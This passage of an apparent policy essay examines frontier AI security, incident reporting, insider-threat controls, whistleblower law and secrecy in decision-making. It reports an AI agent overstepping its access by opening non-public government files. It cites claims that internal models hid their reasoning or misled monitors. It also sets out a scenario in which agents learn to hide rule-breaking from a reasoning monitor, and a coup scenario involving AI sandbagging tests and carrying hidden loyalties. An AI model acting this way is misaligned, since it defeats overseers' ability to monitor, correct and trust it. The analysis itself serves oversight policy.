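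The penalties also differ. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that has to publish a framework. Illinois can impose up to $3 million for repeated violations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The EU's limit is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3 per cent is $600 million.

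Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026, but it adds no legal duty. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These are useful, but as reported, a company could keep all three promises without publishing anything, and no regulator could fine it for breaking them.

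### What officials have obtained so far

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but outsiders can't tell how many incidents developers have reported under it. California's public records law doesn't cover incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use, or employees' reports under the act. The state's Office of Emergency Services must itself compartmentalise the internal-use assessments, restricting access to staff with a specific need to know.

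California's constitution requires lawmakers to justify limits on public access. The Legislature did so in one sentence, saying that such reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is true of some reports, particularly in the first weeks, but the exemption covers every report, including harmless ones, and has no end date.

The public is supposed to get a yearly summary instead, starting on 1 January 2027 in California and a year later in New York. The state must anonymize and aggregate the information. Very few companies train models of this size, so officials may struggle to give specifics without identifying one of them, and may well publish little more than a count of incidents. For example, if they reviewed two incidents in a year and one was a well-known accident at a named company, almost any detail about the other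 would stand out.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026 and requested information about companies' security practices the same month. No replies appear to be public. Article 78 of the AI Act protects trade secrets and other sensitive material that officials obtain, so the public can't tell whether the companies answered fully, evasively or not at all. The Commission could still disclose how many companies it asked, how many answered on time, and whether it had to ask again. The Texas audit of data centres shows that officials can publish a response rate without publishing the responses.

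### Three months to hear about an intrusion

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, 72 to 101 days after the event, depending on when in June it happened.

Most of the time between the intrusion and the notice probably passed before OpenAI knew about the intrusion. Discovery took at least a month and possibly three, and notice followed 10 to 40 days later. A reporting deadline would have shortened only the delay after discovery. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, and New York's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Under both rules, a company that keeps poor logs or doesn't read them can take longer to report an incident than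 one that monitors its agents closely.

Neither law would clearly have applied to this case anyway. In both states, a "critical safety incident" generally involves death, injury or a catastrophic risk. The closest part of the definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that opens some files without deceiving anyone falls outside the definition. Even a reportable incident would have gone to California's emergency office, which may pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but foreign governments aren't listed as recipients.

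A short early notice, including what OpenAI didn't yet know, would have served the Australian government better than a later one. The government was better placed than OpenAI to judge whether the files were sensitive, and it couldn't close the gap in its portal until it knew the gap existed. OpenAI had some reason to wait, since it would have wanted to find out which files the agent had opened before it alarmed anyone. An early notice can also be wrong, as the revised notices from Fireworks AI showed, but California and New York both allow developers to correct a report later.

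California and New York count the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied the complete weights of a leading model and nobody got hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under SB 53, even though much security hardening is meant to prevent such thefts. The European code treats a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, as reportable within five days. This difference also affects what people can conclude from the lack of publicly confirmed thefts.

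### The dispute over Anthropic's partners

Claims about security are hard to check even when a company publishes its standard. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the threats it covers, meaning people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic runs its models partly in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and an outside critic asked whether the managers of those data centres count as sophisticated insiders.

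Either answer is awkward for Anthropic. The managers can apparently get to machines that process the weights, so the exclusion literally covers them. Anthropic would then not be claiming protection against a fairly large group of people at other companies, two or three of which compete with it, and few readers of the policy would have guessed this. If the exclusion doesn't cover the managers, Anthropic is claiming that its weights are safe from people who can reach the racks. The critic thought this claim was probably false and that Anthropic was therefore breaching its own policy.

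The person replying from Anthropic's side took the second position. He took "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and counted partners' employees who can reach the machines but lack that authorisation among the attackers ASL-3 is meant to stop. On this reading, the company was highly protected against those employees. He added that this was his impression, that the decision belonged to others, and that even after asking around he wasn't sure why the definition was worded that way.

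Another defender of the company pointed to the design of Amazon's servers, which Amazon advertises as having "zero operator access", meaning that its own staff have no technical means of reaching customers' data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps. The critic answered that attackers with physical access to hardware have often got past such protections. He guessed that a moderately skilled team with unlimited access to a typical rack could extract the weights unencrypted. Published attacks on secure enclaves partly support him, but an attack is much easier in a laboratory than in a guarded building where colleagues might notice.

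I think the critic's reading of the wording is better and the factual question is still open. The contracts with the partners, the controls at each site and the results of tests against those controls would settle it, but Anthropic has good reason to keep most of that private. It has much less reason to withhold how many people outside the company fall under the exclusion. The critic first spoke of thousands of people and later allowed that the number might be in the tens. Knowing which is right would help a spy very little, but the number makes a large difference to what ASL-3 means.

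California's law would do little to resolve such a dispute. A developer must comply with its own framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, but the law exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. A company that sincerely reads an ambiguous definition in its own favour is probably safe.

### When the company certifies itself

The SL5 draft has the same weakness at a higher level of security. The same employer vets the staff, builds the site and declares both fit for purpose. Thiergart and colleagues leave open what this means for the site's actual security.

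Even an honest security officer can be under pressure to certify a finished data centre, because refusing may hold up a project worth billions of dollars and the people waiting for it decide her pay. However, she knows the building better than any visiting official, and a government that accredits private sites also learns a lot about what happens in them.

Brundage and colleagues don't think publication can fill the gap, since many security details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. They recommend a redacted report for the public and a full one for the board and, in some cases, regulators. They also think independent auditors can't yet rule out serious deception by the company. That would require the highest of their four levels of assurance, and they consider the top two not yet feasible.

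### Scoring the frameworks

Regulators and the public can at least compare what companies promise. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the French non-profit SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 resulting judgements, they published a score, the passage it was based on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

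The overall scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. A company that adopted the best practice among these companies on each criterion would score 54 per cent.

Security belongs to a category called "risk treatment", where the median score was 21 per cent and the best available practices combined would score 54 per cent. The category also includes safeguards against misuse and evidence that a system is safe, so these scores don't measure security alone.

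The study measures written commitments, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge may not reflect what a company does. They also acknowledge that they checked whether a commitment was present more than how good it was, and that scoring involves judgement. The standard they used is demanding and comes from earlier work by some of the same people. On security, a company that keeps quiet about excellent defences will score badly, and lower than one that describes mediocre defences at length. The scores are therefore a better measure of what outsiders could hold a company to than of whether a thief would succeed.

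Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks from AI companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development, which makes it hard to show that a company has broken a commitment. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. SB 53 should help a little with this, since a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must now publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

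### Secrecy and overclassification

There is a serious case for keeping defences secret. An attacker who knows the cap on outgoing data can stay just below it, and one who knows which alarms nobody watches at night can attack then. Sharing these details only with regulators doesn't remove the danger, because a government office that held unredacted descriptions of every developer's defences would be one of the best targets in the world for spies. A small new office may also be easier to break into than the companies it supervises.

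Governments have more experience of secrecy than AI companies do, and two official American inquiries concluded that governments keep too much secret. One of them, a bipartisan commission set up by Congress and chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, argued in 1997 that people respect secrecy more, and protect the most important secrets better, when there are fewer of them. It recommended that classification lapse after ten years unless an agency showed that the particular information still needed protection.

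The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of 2001, found in its 2004 report that security rules encouraged agencies to classify too much and to keep information from one another. Officials could face punishment for sharing something they shouldn't have, but nobody had to answer for the long-term harm of classifying too much. Secrecy also harmed security. In August 2001 the FBI arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, an al-Qaeda member who was taking flying lessons, and the commission thought that publicity about the arrest might have disrupted the plot.

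These inquiries examined intelligence agencies, and nobody has measured how many of an AI company's redactions are unnecessary. Companies also worry about rivals, which agencies mostly don't. But the incentive that the 9/11 Commission described applies fairly well to companies too. A security officer who lets a harmful detail through may cause a theft and lose her job, but she loses nothing by removing a harmless paragraph, and the reader who needed it will probably never find out.

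The Moynihan Commission's remedy would be easy to adapt to SB 53. Each exemption would lapse unless the developer or the state renewed it and gave a reason. The Commission's ten-year period would be far too long in this field. After a year or two, a description of a control that the company has since replaced is of little use to a thief, but the public could still use it to check whether the company had kept its promises.

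Companies can also disclose that a control exists without revealing its settings, as Anthropic did when it described its egress limit but withheld the rate. This showed readers what sort of protection to ask other developers about, and it seems to have given thieves little or no help.

### Models that outsiders don't know about

Redactions show that something is missing, but a model that a company uses only internally may leave no such sign. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* points out that the models behind the leading chatbots each spent months inside their companies before release. During that time, the public, policymakers and outside auditors couldn't see what dangers the models might pose. The article argues for more oversight of these models while protecting them from rivals and foreign states. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, likewise wants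 safeguards to cover risky uses out of public view as well as public releases.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal use, notes that an internal model may have different safeguards and permissions from the product that customers later see. The primer also describes "privileged access", given to a few employees or other AI systems, and "privileged application", the use of the model for especially valuable work such as automating AI research. A model with fewer safeguards and permission to change the company's own code could do damage long before anyone outside the company knew it existed.

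SB 53 requires public reports on only some models with restricted access. A developer must publish a report when it "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. Giving someone access mainly to evaluate the model doesn't count. A restricted release to selected customers probably does, so a model like Claude Mythos Preview would need a report even though most people couldn't use it. A model that only the company's own researchers use never needs one.

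California's emergency office gets summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Suppose a company starts using a new model on 1 February, sends a summary on 1 April, finishes its assessment of the model the next day, and releases the model on 15 July. The state would hear about the assessment at the start of July, after five months of use, and the public two weeks later. If the company never released the model, the public would never hear of it. In the EU, the AI Act doesn't apply to research and testing before a model reaches the market, so how much internal use it covers is open to argument.

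Outsiders sometimes learn about internal models through accidents. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 became public partly because the victim was another company, which noticed the intrusion and published an account of it. If an agent had done the same damage inside its developer's network, the public might never have learned of it unless an employee or an embedded evaluator raised it.

Companies have real reasons to keep an unreleased model secret. Rivals who learn that it exists can infer that a method works, and an announcement may attract thieves before the defences are ready. Those reasons apply mainly to what the model can do and how the company built it. A yearly statement that the company is using a model more capable than any it sells would reveal almost nothing to a foreign intelligence service, which will already assume this. It would also give a regulator a reason to ask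 for the risk assessment.

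## Can employees still report a danger?

When a company uses a model only internally, its own staff are the people most likely to notice a problem with it. Brad Carson, who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says in a statement from Senator Coons's office (2025) that employees have "firsthand knowledge of practices that may jeopardize public safety". Employees who saw a bad test result can also tell whether the company softened or withheld it, while Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders can rarely tell this from public information.

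When a company lets outsiders see less, it depends more on its employees' willingness to report dangers. But protecting against insider threats means watching for people who collect documents and share their contents, and a whistleblower may do both.

### Measures against insiders

Several measures in RAND's study of know-how affect people who report dangers. At ISL3, the third of its five levels, staff sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment. Each agreement names the compartment's codeword and sets out the consequences of sharing information with people in other compartments. A spy would sign without intending to comply, so the agreement mostly restrains people who take contracts seriously, including most potential whistleblowers. It could protect whistleblowers without helping spies by stating that it doesn't restrict reports to certain authorities, but Brass-Gershovich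 and colleagues don't describe such a clause.

Behaviour monitoring also starts at ISL3. Software learns each employee's normal habits and flags departures from them, such as a sudden rise in the number of files opened. At ISL4 the company combines this with building-entry logs, travel, unusual meetings, and the content of communications. An engineer gathering evidence of a danger can trigger the same flags as a thief.

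Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, of whom two are spies and 20 are gathering evidence of a danger. If monitoring software flags 90 per cent of both groups and 1 per cent of everyone else, it will flag about 50 people: two spies, 18 potential whistleblowers and 30 others. Better software could flag fewer of the others, but it would have trouble clearing the potential whistleblowers, because their behaviour resembles theft. Only an investigator who asks why they opened the files can tell them apart from the spies, and by then they know the company is watching them.

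ISL4 also requires staff with access to the most sensitive know-how to report relationships that could create a conflict of interest or expose them to pressure. A spy will leave out his handler, so the company will mainly collect honest employees' outside contacts, such as a friend at an evaluation organisation. The form is still useful if investigators later discover the handler, because the omission is evidence against the spy.

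Publication review, another ISL4 measure, has the reasonable purpose of stopping careless leaks in papers, blog posts and social media. It can't identify spies either, because they wouldn't submit what they pass on for review. A reviewer could also remove criticism along with secrets. A company could reduce this risk by giving reviewers a deadline and making them explain each cut in writing.

Canary traps are false details that a company plants in documents to trace leaks. They identify a leaker without revealing the motive. If 40 people belong to a compartment, six details with two versions each make 64 different copies of a document, enough to give everyone their own. Quoting a passage with three of those details narrows the search to about five people. An employee who unknowingly repeats a false detail also lets the company truthfully deny part of her report. The trap shouldn't expose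 an employee whose report stays with a regulator, but it may if officials show the company the text.

The same study lists whistleblower protection as a security measure from ISL2 upwards, so a company that monitors its staff but punishes them for reporting problems doesn't meet ISL3. However, the measure covers "security concerns (including insider abuses)", so it may not protect an employee who reports that a model deceives its testers.

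### OpenAI's exit agreements

Confidentiality agreements became a public issue in May 2024, when the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's exit papers barred departing employees from ever criticising the company or mentioning the agreement. Those who refused to sign risked losing company shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken back earned shares and wouldn't do so. It dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it. That July, whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator, the SEC, that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from contacting officials.

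These changes made it much easier for former employees to give their opinions, but helped less with disclosing facts, because departing employees must still keep the company's confidential information secret. A former employee can say that OpenAI is careless, but she may not be free to describe the test result that convinced her. Confidentiality agreements and retaliation were still concerns in June 2025, when more than 20 public interest organisations cited them in urging Congress to protect AI whistleblowers, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*.

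### What the law protects

The whistleblower chapter of *California SB 53* (2025) bars developers from adopting or enforcing contracts that stop certain employees from reporting specified dangers to specified people. The EU has applied its 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would add U.S. federal protection, but it was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Bill Overview*.

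| | California's SB 53 | EU rules | US federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents; all employees for breaches of law | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants, and people who help them | Current and former employees and contractors |
| Which dangers count | A catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law, security gaps that could allow theft, and substantial dangers that a company fails to address |
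| Who may receive a report | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and certain colleagues | The employer, the authorities, and sometimes the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, and colleagues who can act |
| Company secrets | A contract can't block a protected report | Allowed if the reporter reasonably thinks it necessary | A contract can't waive the protection |
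| Classified evidence | The act gives way to a conflicting federal contract | Rules on classified information still apply | Not mentioned; only "lawful" acts are protected |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also be helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify under the law's wording. Few engineers could estimate a death toll for a fault they had just found, so the threshold may well deter people from reporting real dangers.

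A breach of the company's own published safety framework is easier to report. SB 53 makes such a breach unlawful for the largest developers, and California's general labour law protects any employee who reports a breach of law to the authorities. An engineer who knows her company skipped a test it promised to run doesn't have to show that anyone would have died. This route depends on what the framework promises, though, and many frameworks are vague.

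SB 53 doesn't protect contractors, which is a large gap because developers often use them to test models, as LawAI notes. Early drafts of the law did cover them, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*. The EU whistleblower directive covers contractors and also protects relatives from retaliation. LawAI thinks protecting relatives matters in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. But the directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so an engineer employed in California would probably struggle to rely on it.

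An employee who sues under SB 53 must show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can order temporary relief before the case ends, and when deciding whether to, it must consider the effect on other employees who might speak up. The threat of a lawsuit is a much better deterrent than the state's fine for retaliation, which is only $10,000, or 0.002 per cent of the yearly revenue of the smallest company in the law's top category.

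The federal bill would offer reinstatement and double back pay. It would also protect people who report weak security, so an engineer could tell Congress that her company's model weights were easy to steal. *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), from the AI whistleblower support group AIWI, would extend the bill's protection to public disclosures when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious. The EU directive already has a similar rule.

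Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists outside evaluators among the people who may receive a protected report. An employee who tells METR about a danger may be doing her job, but she can't count on these laws to protect her if her employer decides that she disclosed too much.

Classified evidence is harder to report than company secrets. Under SB 53, a covered employee can describe a document to the attorney general even if the company has given it a codeword, because a codeword doesn't make it classified. If the evidence came from a classified government contract, giving it to an official without clearance could be a crime. SB 53 doesn't apply where it conflicts with such a contract, and the federal bill provides no special channel for classified evidence. Under separate American laws, intelligence contractors can report to inspectors general and the intelligence committees of Congress.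 An AI engineer would need to know about these routes before she had something urgent to report.

### What employees disclosed in 2026

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic that September, he warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. These statements showed the public how worried insiders were, but they didn't describe a particular fault that a regulator could investigate.

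David Robinson, who had overseen safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches, resigned and published a somewhat more specific essay in The Atlantic about the company's culture. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, he cited an incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. He argued that OpenAI relies too much on fixing problems after they appear. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary, according to Financial Express' *'Not nearly careful enough'*.

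The most detailed claims about unreleased models came from anonymous sources. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources. They said that some internal models had hidden how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. Some tests reportedly became impossible to control. The number of sources makes the general picture fairly credible, but outsiders can't check how often this happened or whether the companies have since fixed it. Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is a good argument for letting someone outside hear such reports.

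The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October disclosed more about how it treats its staff than about its models. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected them of leaking secret model designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their chats with the outside researcher to delete automatically. The dismissed researchers said they had warned colleagues about possible new designs that could make models harder to understand, but the public did not learn what the designs were.

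Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but not what he had done wrong. Jasmine Wang said she was dismissed for opening an executive's email. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), she explains that she had once needed access to the inbox and couldn't get the IT department to revoke it. Koch (2026) reports in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that Wang says she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes. An access log would not show whether she opened it by accident.

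OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Its statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), refers to a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. OpenAI's account could be true. Model designs are valuable secrets, and Anthropic withholds them even from METR. OpenAI had also tolerated open criticism before. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes an earlier post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

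The dismissals could discourage other employees even if they were justified. In their letter, quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*, the researchers say that abrupt dismissals like theirs are "chilling the open culture" at the company. They have an interest in saying so, and nobody has measured the effect. But if colleagues don't know which conversation OpenAI objected to, their safest choice is to avoid outside evaluators altogether. OpenAI could have given the three researchers a private written explanation and told the remaining staff which kinds of contact are allowed.

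### A problem split between two compartments

Reporting is even harder when nobody knows enough to recognise the danger. Suppose a company has a program that reads its AI agents' reasoning and raises an alert when an agent plans to break a rule. The training team, which includes an engineer named Maya, starts rewarding the model for reasoning that raises no alerts, and alerts fall from 100 a week to five. Maya is slightly uneasy about the method, but the model seems to be behaving better.

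Tom works on network security in another compartment. His logs show that the agents still make about 100 forbidden, blocked attempts a week to reach the internet. He assumes the monitoring program is catching them too. If Maya and Tom compared their numbers, they would see that the agents are probably still breaking the rule and have learned not to mention it in their reasoning.

The two employees can't tell each other what they know because their compartment agreements forbid it. If each tells a manager, only someone cleared for both compartments can connect the two reports. That person may be the research director who approved the new reward and wants to release the model on time.

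The attorney general could receive reports from both Maya and Tom, but neither has much reason to make one. Each knows of something odd, which falls far short of a "specific and substantial danger". If they did report outside the company, they might choose different recipients. If each were equally likely to pick any of four offices, the chance of both picking the same one would be one in four. An embedded evaluator could connect the reports if she were allowed to speak to both of them, and so could a journalist, but SB 53 wouldn't protect Maya or Tom for telling either.

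The best existing channel is the anonymous internal one that SB 53 requires large developers to provide. The company must update the person who made a report every month, and must share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If Maya reports on 10 April, Tom reports on 20 May and the directors see both reports on 30 June, they could connect the two 81 days after the first report. They would need to read the reports themselves, since a summary such as "two minor concerns about monitoring" would hide the connection.

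The law also sets a higher bar for protection than for reporting. Maya can use the channel if she believes in good faith that her information indicates a serious danger, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause" to believe it. LawAI points out that someone could use the channel properly and still have no claim under this part of the law if the company identified and punished her. A company could fix this itself by accepting reports of minor oddities and promising not to punish anyone who makes one honestly.

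It could also have a small team, independent of the research managers, read every report as it arrives. Each report would name the model, the safeguard and the date of the change. Within a day of Tom's report, the team would notice that his and Maya's concerned the same agents, and could take the matter directly to the board. Its members would need careful vetting, like safety researchers who cross compartments. But they could see the problem from Maya's five alerts and Tom's 100 blocked attempts alone, without access to the training recipe or the network plans.

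## What changes when the decision-makers themselves are protected?

A warning that reaches the board still has to persuade the people in charge, who have protections of their own. Bodyguards and locked lobbies protect them from violence, while closed briefings limited to a few cleared people protect their plans from spies but also keep critics from hearing those plans. Each kind of protection needs its own justification, because a threat to an executive's life doesn't justify keeping her decisions secret.

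### Threats and bodyguards

At about 3:40 a.m. on 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Security guards put out the fire and nobody was hurt, Thubron reports in *Sam Altman's San Francisco home targeted by Molotov cocktail and gunfire*. Police later detained a 20-year-old outside OpenAI's offices, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building. Two days after the firebombing, a passenger in a car appeared to fire a shot at the house. Police booked two people for negligent discharge of a gun, so it is unclear whether the shooting was related to AI.

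The firebombing suspect has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026, *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, Wall Street Journal). In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*). Ellis and colleagues also describe a man who slipped into Anthropic's lobby on 15 April behind an employee with a badge. He told a guard that one of the company's executives was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. Another man, who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name, allegedly threatened its employees' children, so ordinary staff need some protection too.

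Companies were already spending more on security before these incidents, largely because of the murder of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in December 2024. A quarter of S&P 500 chief executives received personal and home security, up from 18 per cent a year earlier, according to Axios' *Spending on CEO security surged over the last year* (2025). By a broader measure, the share of companies giving top executives any security benefit rose from 23.5 per cent in 2021 to 39.7 per cent in 2025, and the median package rose from about $44,000 to $136,000, according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *The backlash against Big Tech is getting violent*. The software company Strategy told investors in October 2025 that it had raised the yearly cap on its chairman's security from $1.4 million to $2 million, according to Fortune (2025). None of these figures covers OpenAI or Anthropic, which were privately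 held and didn't have to publish theirs.

There is much less evidence on whether executives have become harder to question. Ellis and colleagues report that some are reconsidering how they talk publicly about their products. But there seem to be no good public data on whether AI companies have held fewer open meetings, moved protesters further away or turned down more interviews.

Altman connected the attack with press criticism. In a blog post that night, he mentioned an "incendiary article" about him and wrote that he had underestimated the power of words, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman shares family photo after Molotov attack*. Mother Jones' *After the Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026) identifies the article as a New Yorker investigation, published that Monday, for which more than 100 people gave interviews. The dates don't support a strong link between the article and the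 attack. According to police records described in Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026), the suspect, who is from Texas, checked into a San Francisco hotel that same Monday, so the article probably didn't prompt his trip. Altman also said he welcomed good-faith criticism.

Protecting an executive mostly requires keeping her future whereabouts secret. An attacker could use tomorrow's route but would gain little from a list of the officials she met last month. A company can therefore publish her meetings a few weeks late, and can hold public events with bag searches or a video link.

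### The Bay of Pigs

Leaders also have good reasons to keep plans to themselves, since an opponent who learns of a plan early can prepare for it. The Bay of Pigs invasion is the usual example of the risks of deciding in a small circle. In April 1961, about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed there to overthrow Fidel Castro, and his forces defeated them within three days.

President Kennedy set up a commission under General Maxwell Taylor to find out what had gone wrong. According to the National Security Archive (2000), which publishes declassified documents, the commission concluded that officials should have recognised by November 1960, five months before the landing, that the CIA couldn't run the operation covertly. The CIA's inspector general also investigated and concluded that the agency should have asked experienced officers outside the project to appraise the plan (Kirkpatrick,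 1961, *Survey Report by CIA Inspector General Kirkpatrick*).

Secrecy made such an appraisal less likely. Roger Hilsman, who headed the State Department's intelligence bureau, later recalled asking whether his Cuba experts could study the plan. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, refused because so few people were allowed to know about it. Kennedy believed that if the landing failed, the exiles could escape to the mountains and fight as guerrillas. But the planners had moved the landing to a site about 80 miles from those mountains, with swamp in between, and anyone with a map could have pointed this out. The CIA's *Memorandum Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* (1961) shows that six weeks after the defeat, Taylor's group was still asking whether anyone had briefed the exiles on this fallback. Secrecy also did little to keep the operation from Castro, since American newspapers had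 reported on the exiles' training months earlier.

Secrecy can't explain the whole failure, though, because some critics did reach Kennedy. Senator William Fulbright argued against the invasion at a meeting that April, and the president's adviser Arthur Schlesinger opposed it in writing. Kennedy approved it anyway, then cancelled an air strike that the planners considered essential. The reviewers weren't neutral. Taylor's three colleagues were the president's brother, the CIA director who had overseen the operation, and the head of the navy, who belonged to the group of military chiefs that had reviewed the plan.

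Small secret groups can also decide well. In October 1962, Kennedy and about a dozen advisers secretly debated for nearly a week how to respond to Soviet missiles in Cuba, and many historians credit that debate with helping to avoid a war. The advisers argued for competing options, whereas the officials who vouched for the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961 were largely the ones who had planned it.

The Bay of Pigs is a single case and can't show how often secret decisions go wrong, but it does support a precaution that takes little effort. A company deciding in secret whether to release a model could show the full plan to a cleared person who didn't work on it, and let her argue against it before the decision. The company should also let people learn from mistakes afterwards. By contrast, the original of Kirkpatrick's report on the Bay of Pigs spent the Cold War in a safe in the CIA director's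 office, according to The GW Hatchet's *Gelman houses last surviving copy of Bay of Pigs document* (1998).

### How exclusive access could help someone seize power

A small group usually needs many other people to carry out its plans, and even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this dependence. If AI systems could do these jobs and obeyed only one person, that person could manage without the people who do them now.

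The argument concerns AI systems that would surpass top human experts at weapons design, hacking and political strategy, far beyond what systems could do in April 2025. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a leading company could run between a million and ten billion copies of such a system by 2030. They divide the company's expected computing power, 10²³ operations a second, by estimates of a human brain's, which range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. The result is rough, as its wide range shows, and it assumes that AI would be as efficient as a brain.

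Such AI systems would be less useful for seizing power if many people had them, because rivals could keep each other in check, but security measures could help concentrate access. A government might merge several developers into one to keep out spies. A company might bar ordinary employees from using its AI's strongest abilities for security reasons, while its chief executive demanded unmonitored use to work faster. A head of state could make the same demand on national security grounds. Once AI did most of the research, few human researchers might be left to notice or object.

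A leader with exclusive access could order the AI to give later models a hidden loyalty to her, and the army might then buy them. She could also use it to hack into military robots already in service, or to plan a more traditional coup. If she told the AI to do badly on tests, outsiders might not know what it could do.

Nobody has staged such a coup, and Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would want to try. A leader who tried would have to trust the AI to hand over the power it helped take. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* thinks an attempt would make it very easy for AI systems with their own aims to take power instead. That risk should deter a sensible leader, but it also makes an attempt by a reckless one more dangerous to everyone else.

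Some of RAND's experts advise letting very few people have access to a model's weights. That makes theft harder, but it may make abuse easier if those people are all senior executives. A company can reduce both risks by letting very few people copy the weights while letting many employees use the model and see what others use it for. When a model has abilities too dangerous to make public, Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing them with several trusted groups, such as auditors and representatives of different branches of government.

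### The case for one government-backed project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the danger of a chief executive becoming too powerful is a reason to bring in the government. In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that the leading American developers would join a single national effort by 2027 or 2028, perhaps through defence contracts. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. In late 2026 the leading developers were still separate companies.

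Aschenbrenner makes his case for security in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He cites an unnamed expert who thought China could probably steal the weights even after a private crash programme to secure them, if that were its top priority. The expert thought getting the chance of theft below 10 per cent would more or less require a government project. A government can vet staff more thoroughly, threaten leakers with prison and draw on its intelligence agencies' experience. Aschenbrenner accepts that this would slow research, but he would rather American developers worked at 90 per cent of their speed than lost their whole lead to theft.

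*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, is less confident that a single project would improve security. It shares two authors with *AI-Enabled Coups*, so the two works aren't independent. A single project would have fewer security systems for attackers to break into and more money to spend on them. But it would be a more tempting target, and states might attack it sooner.

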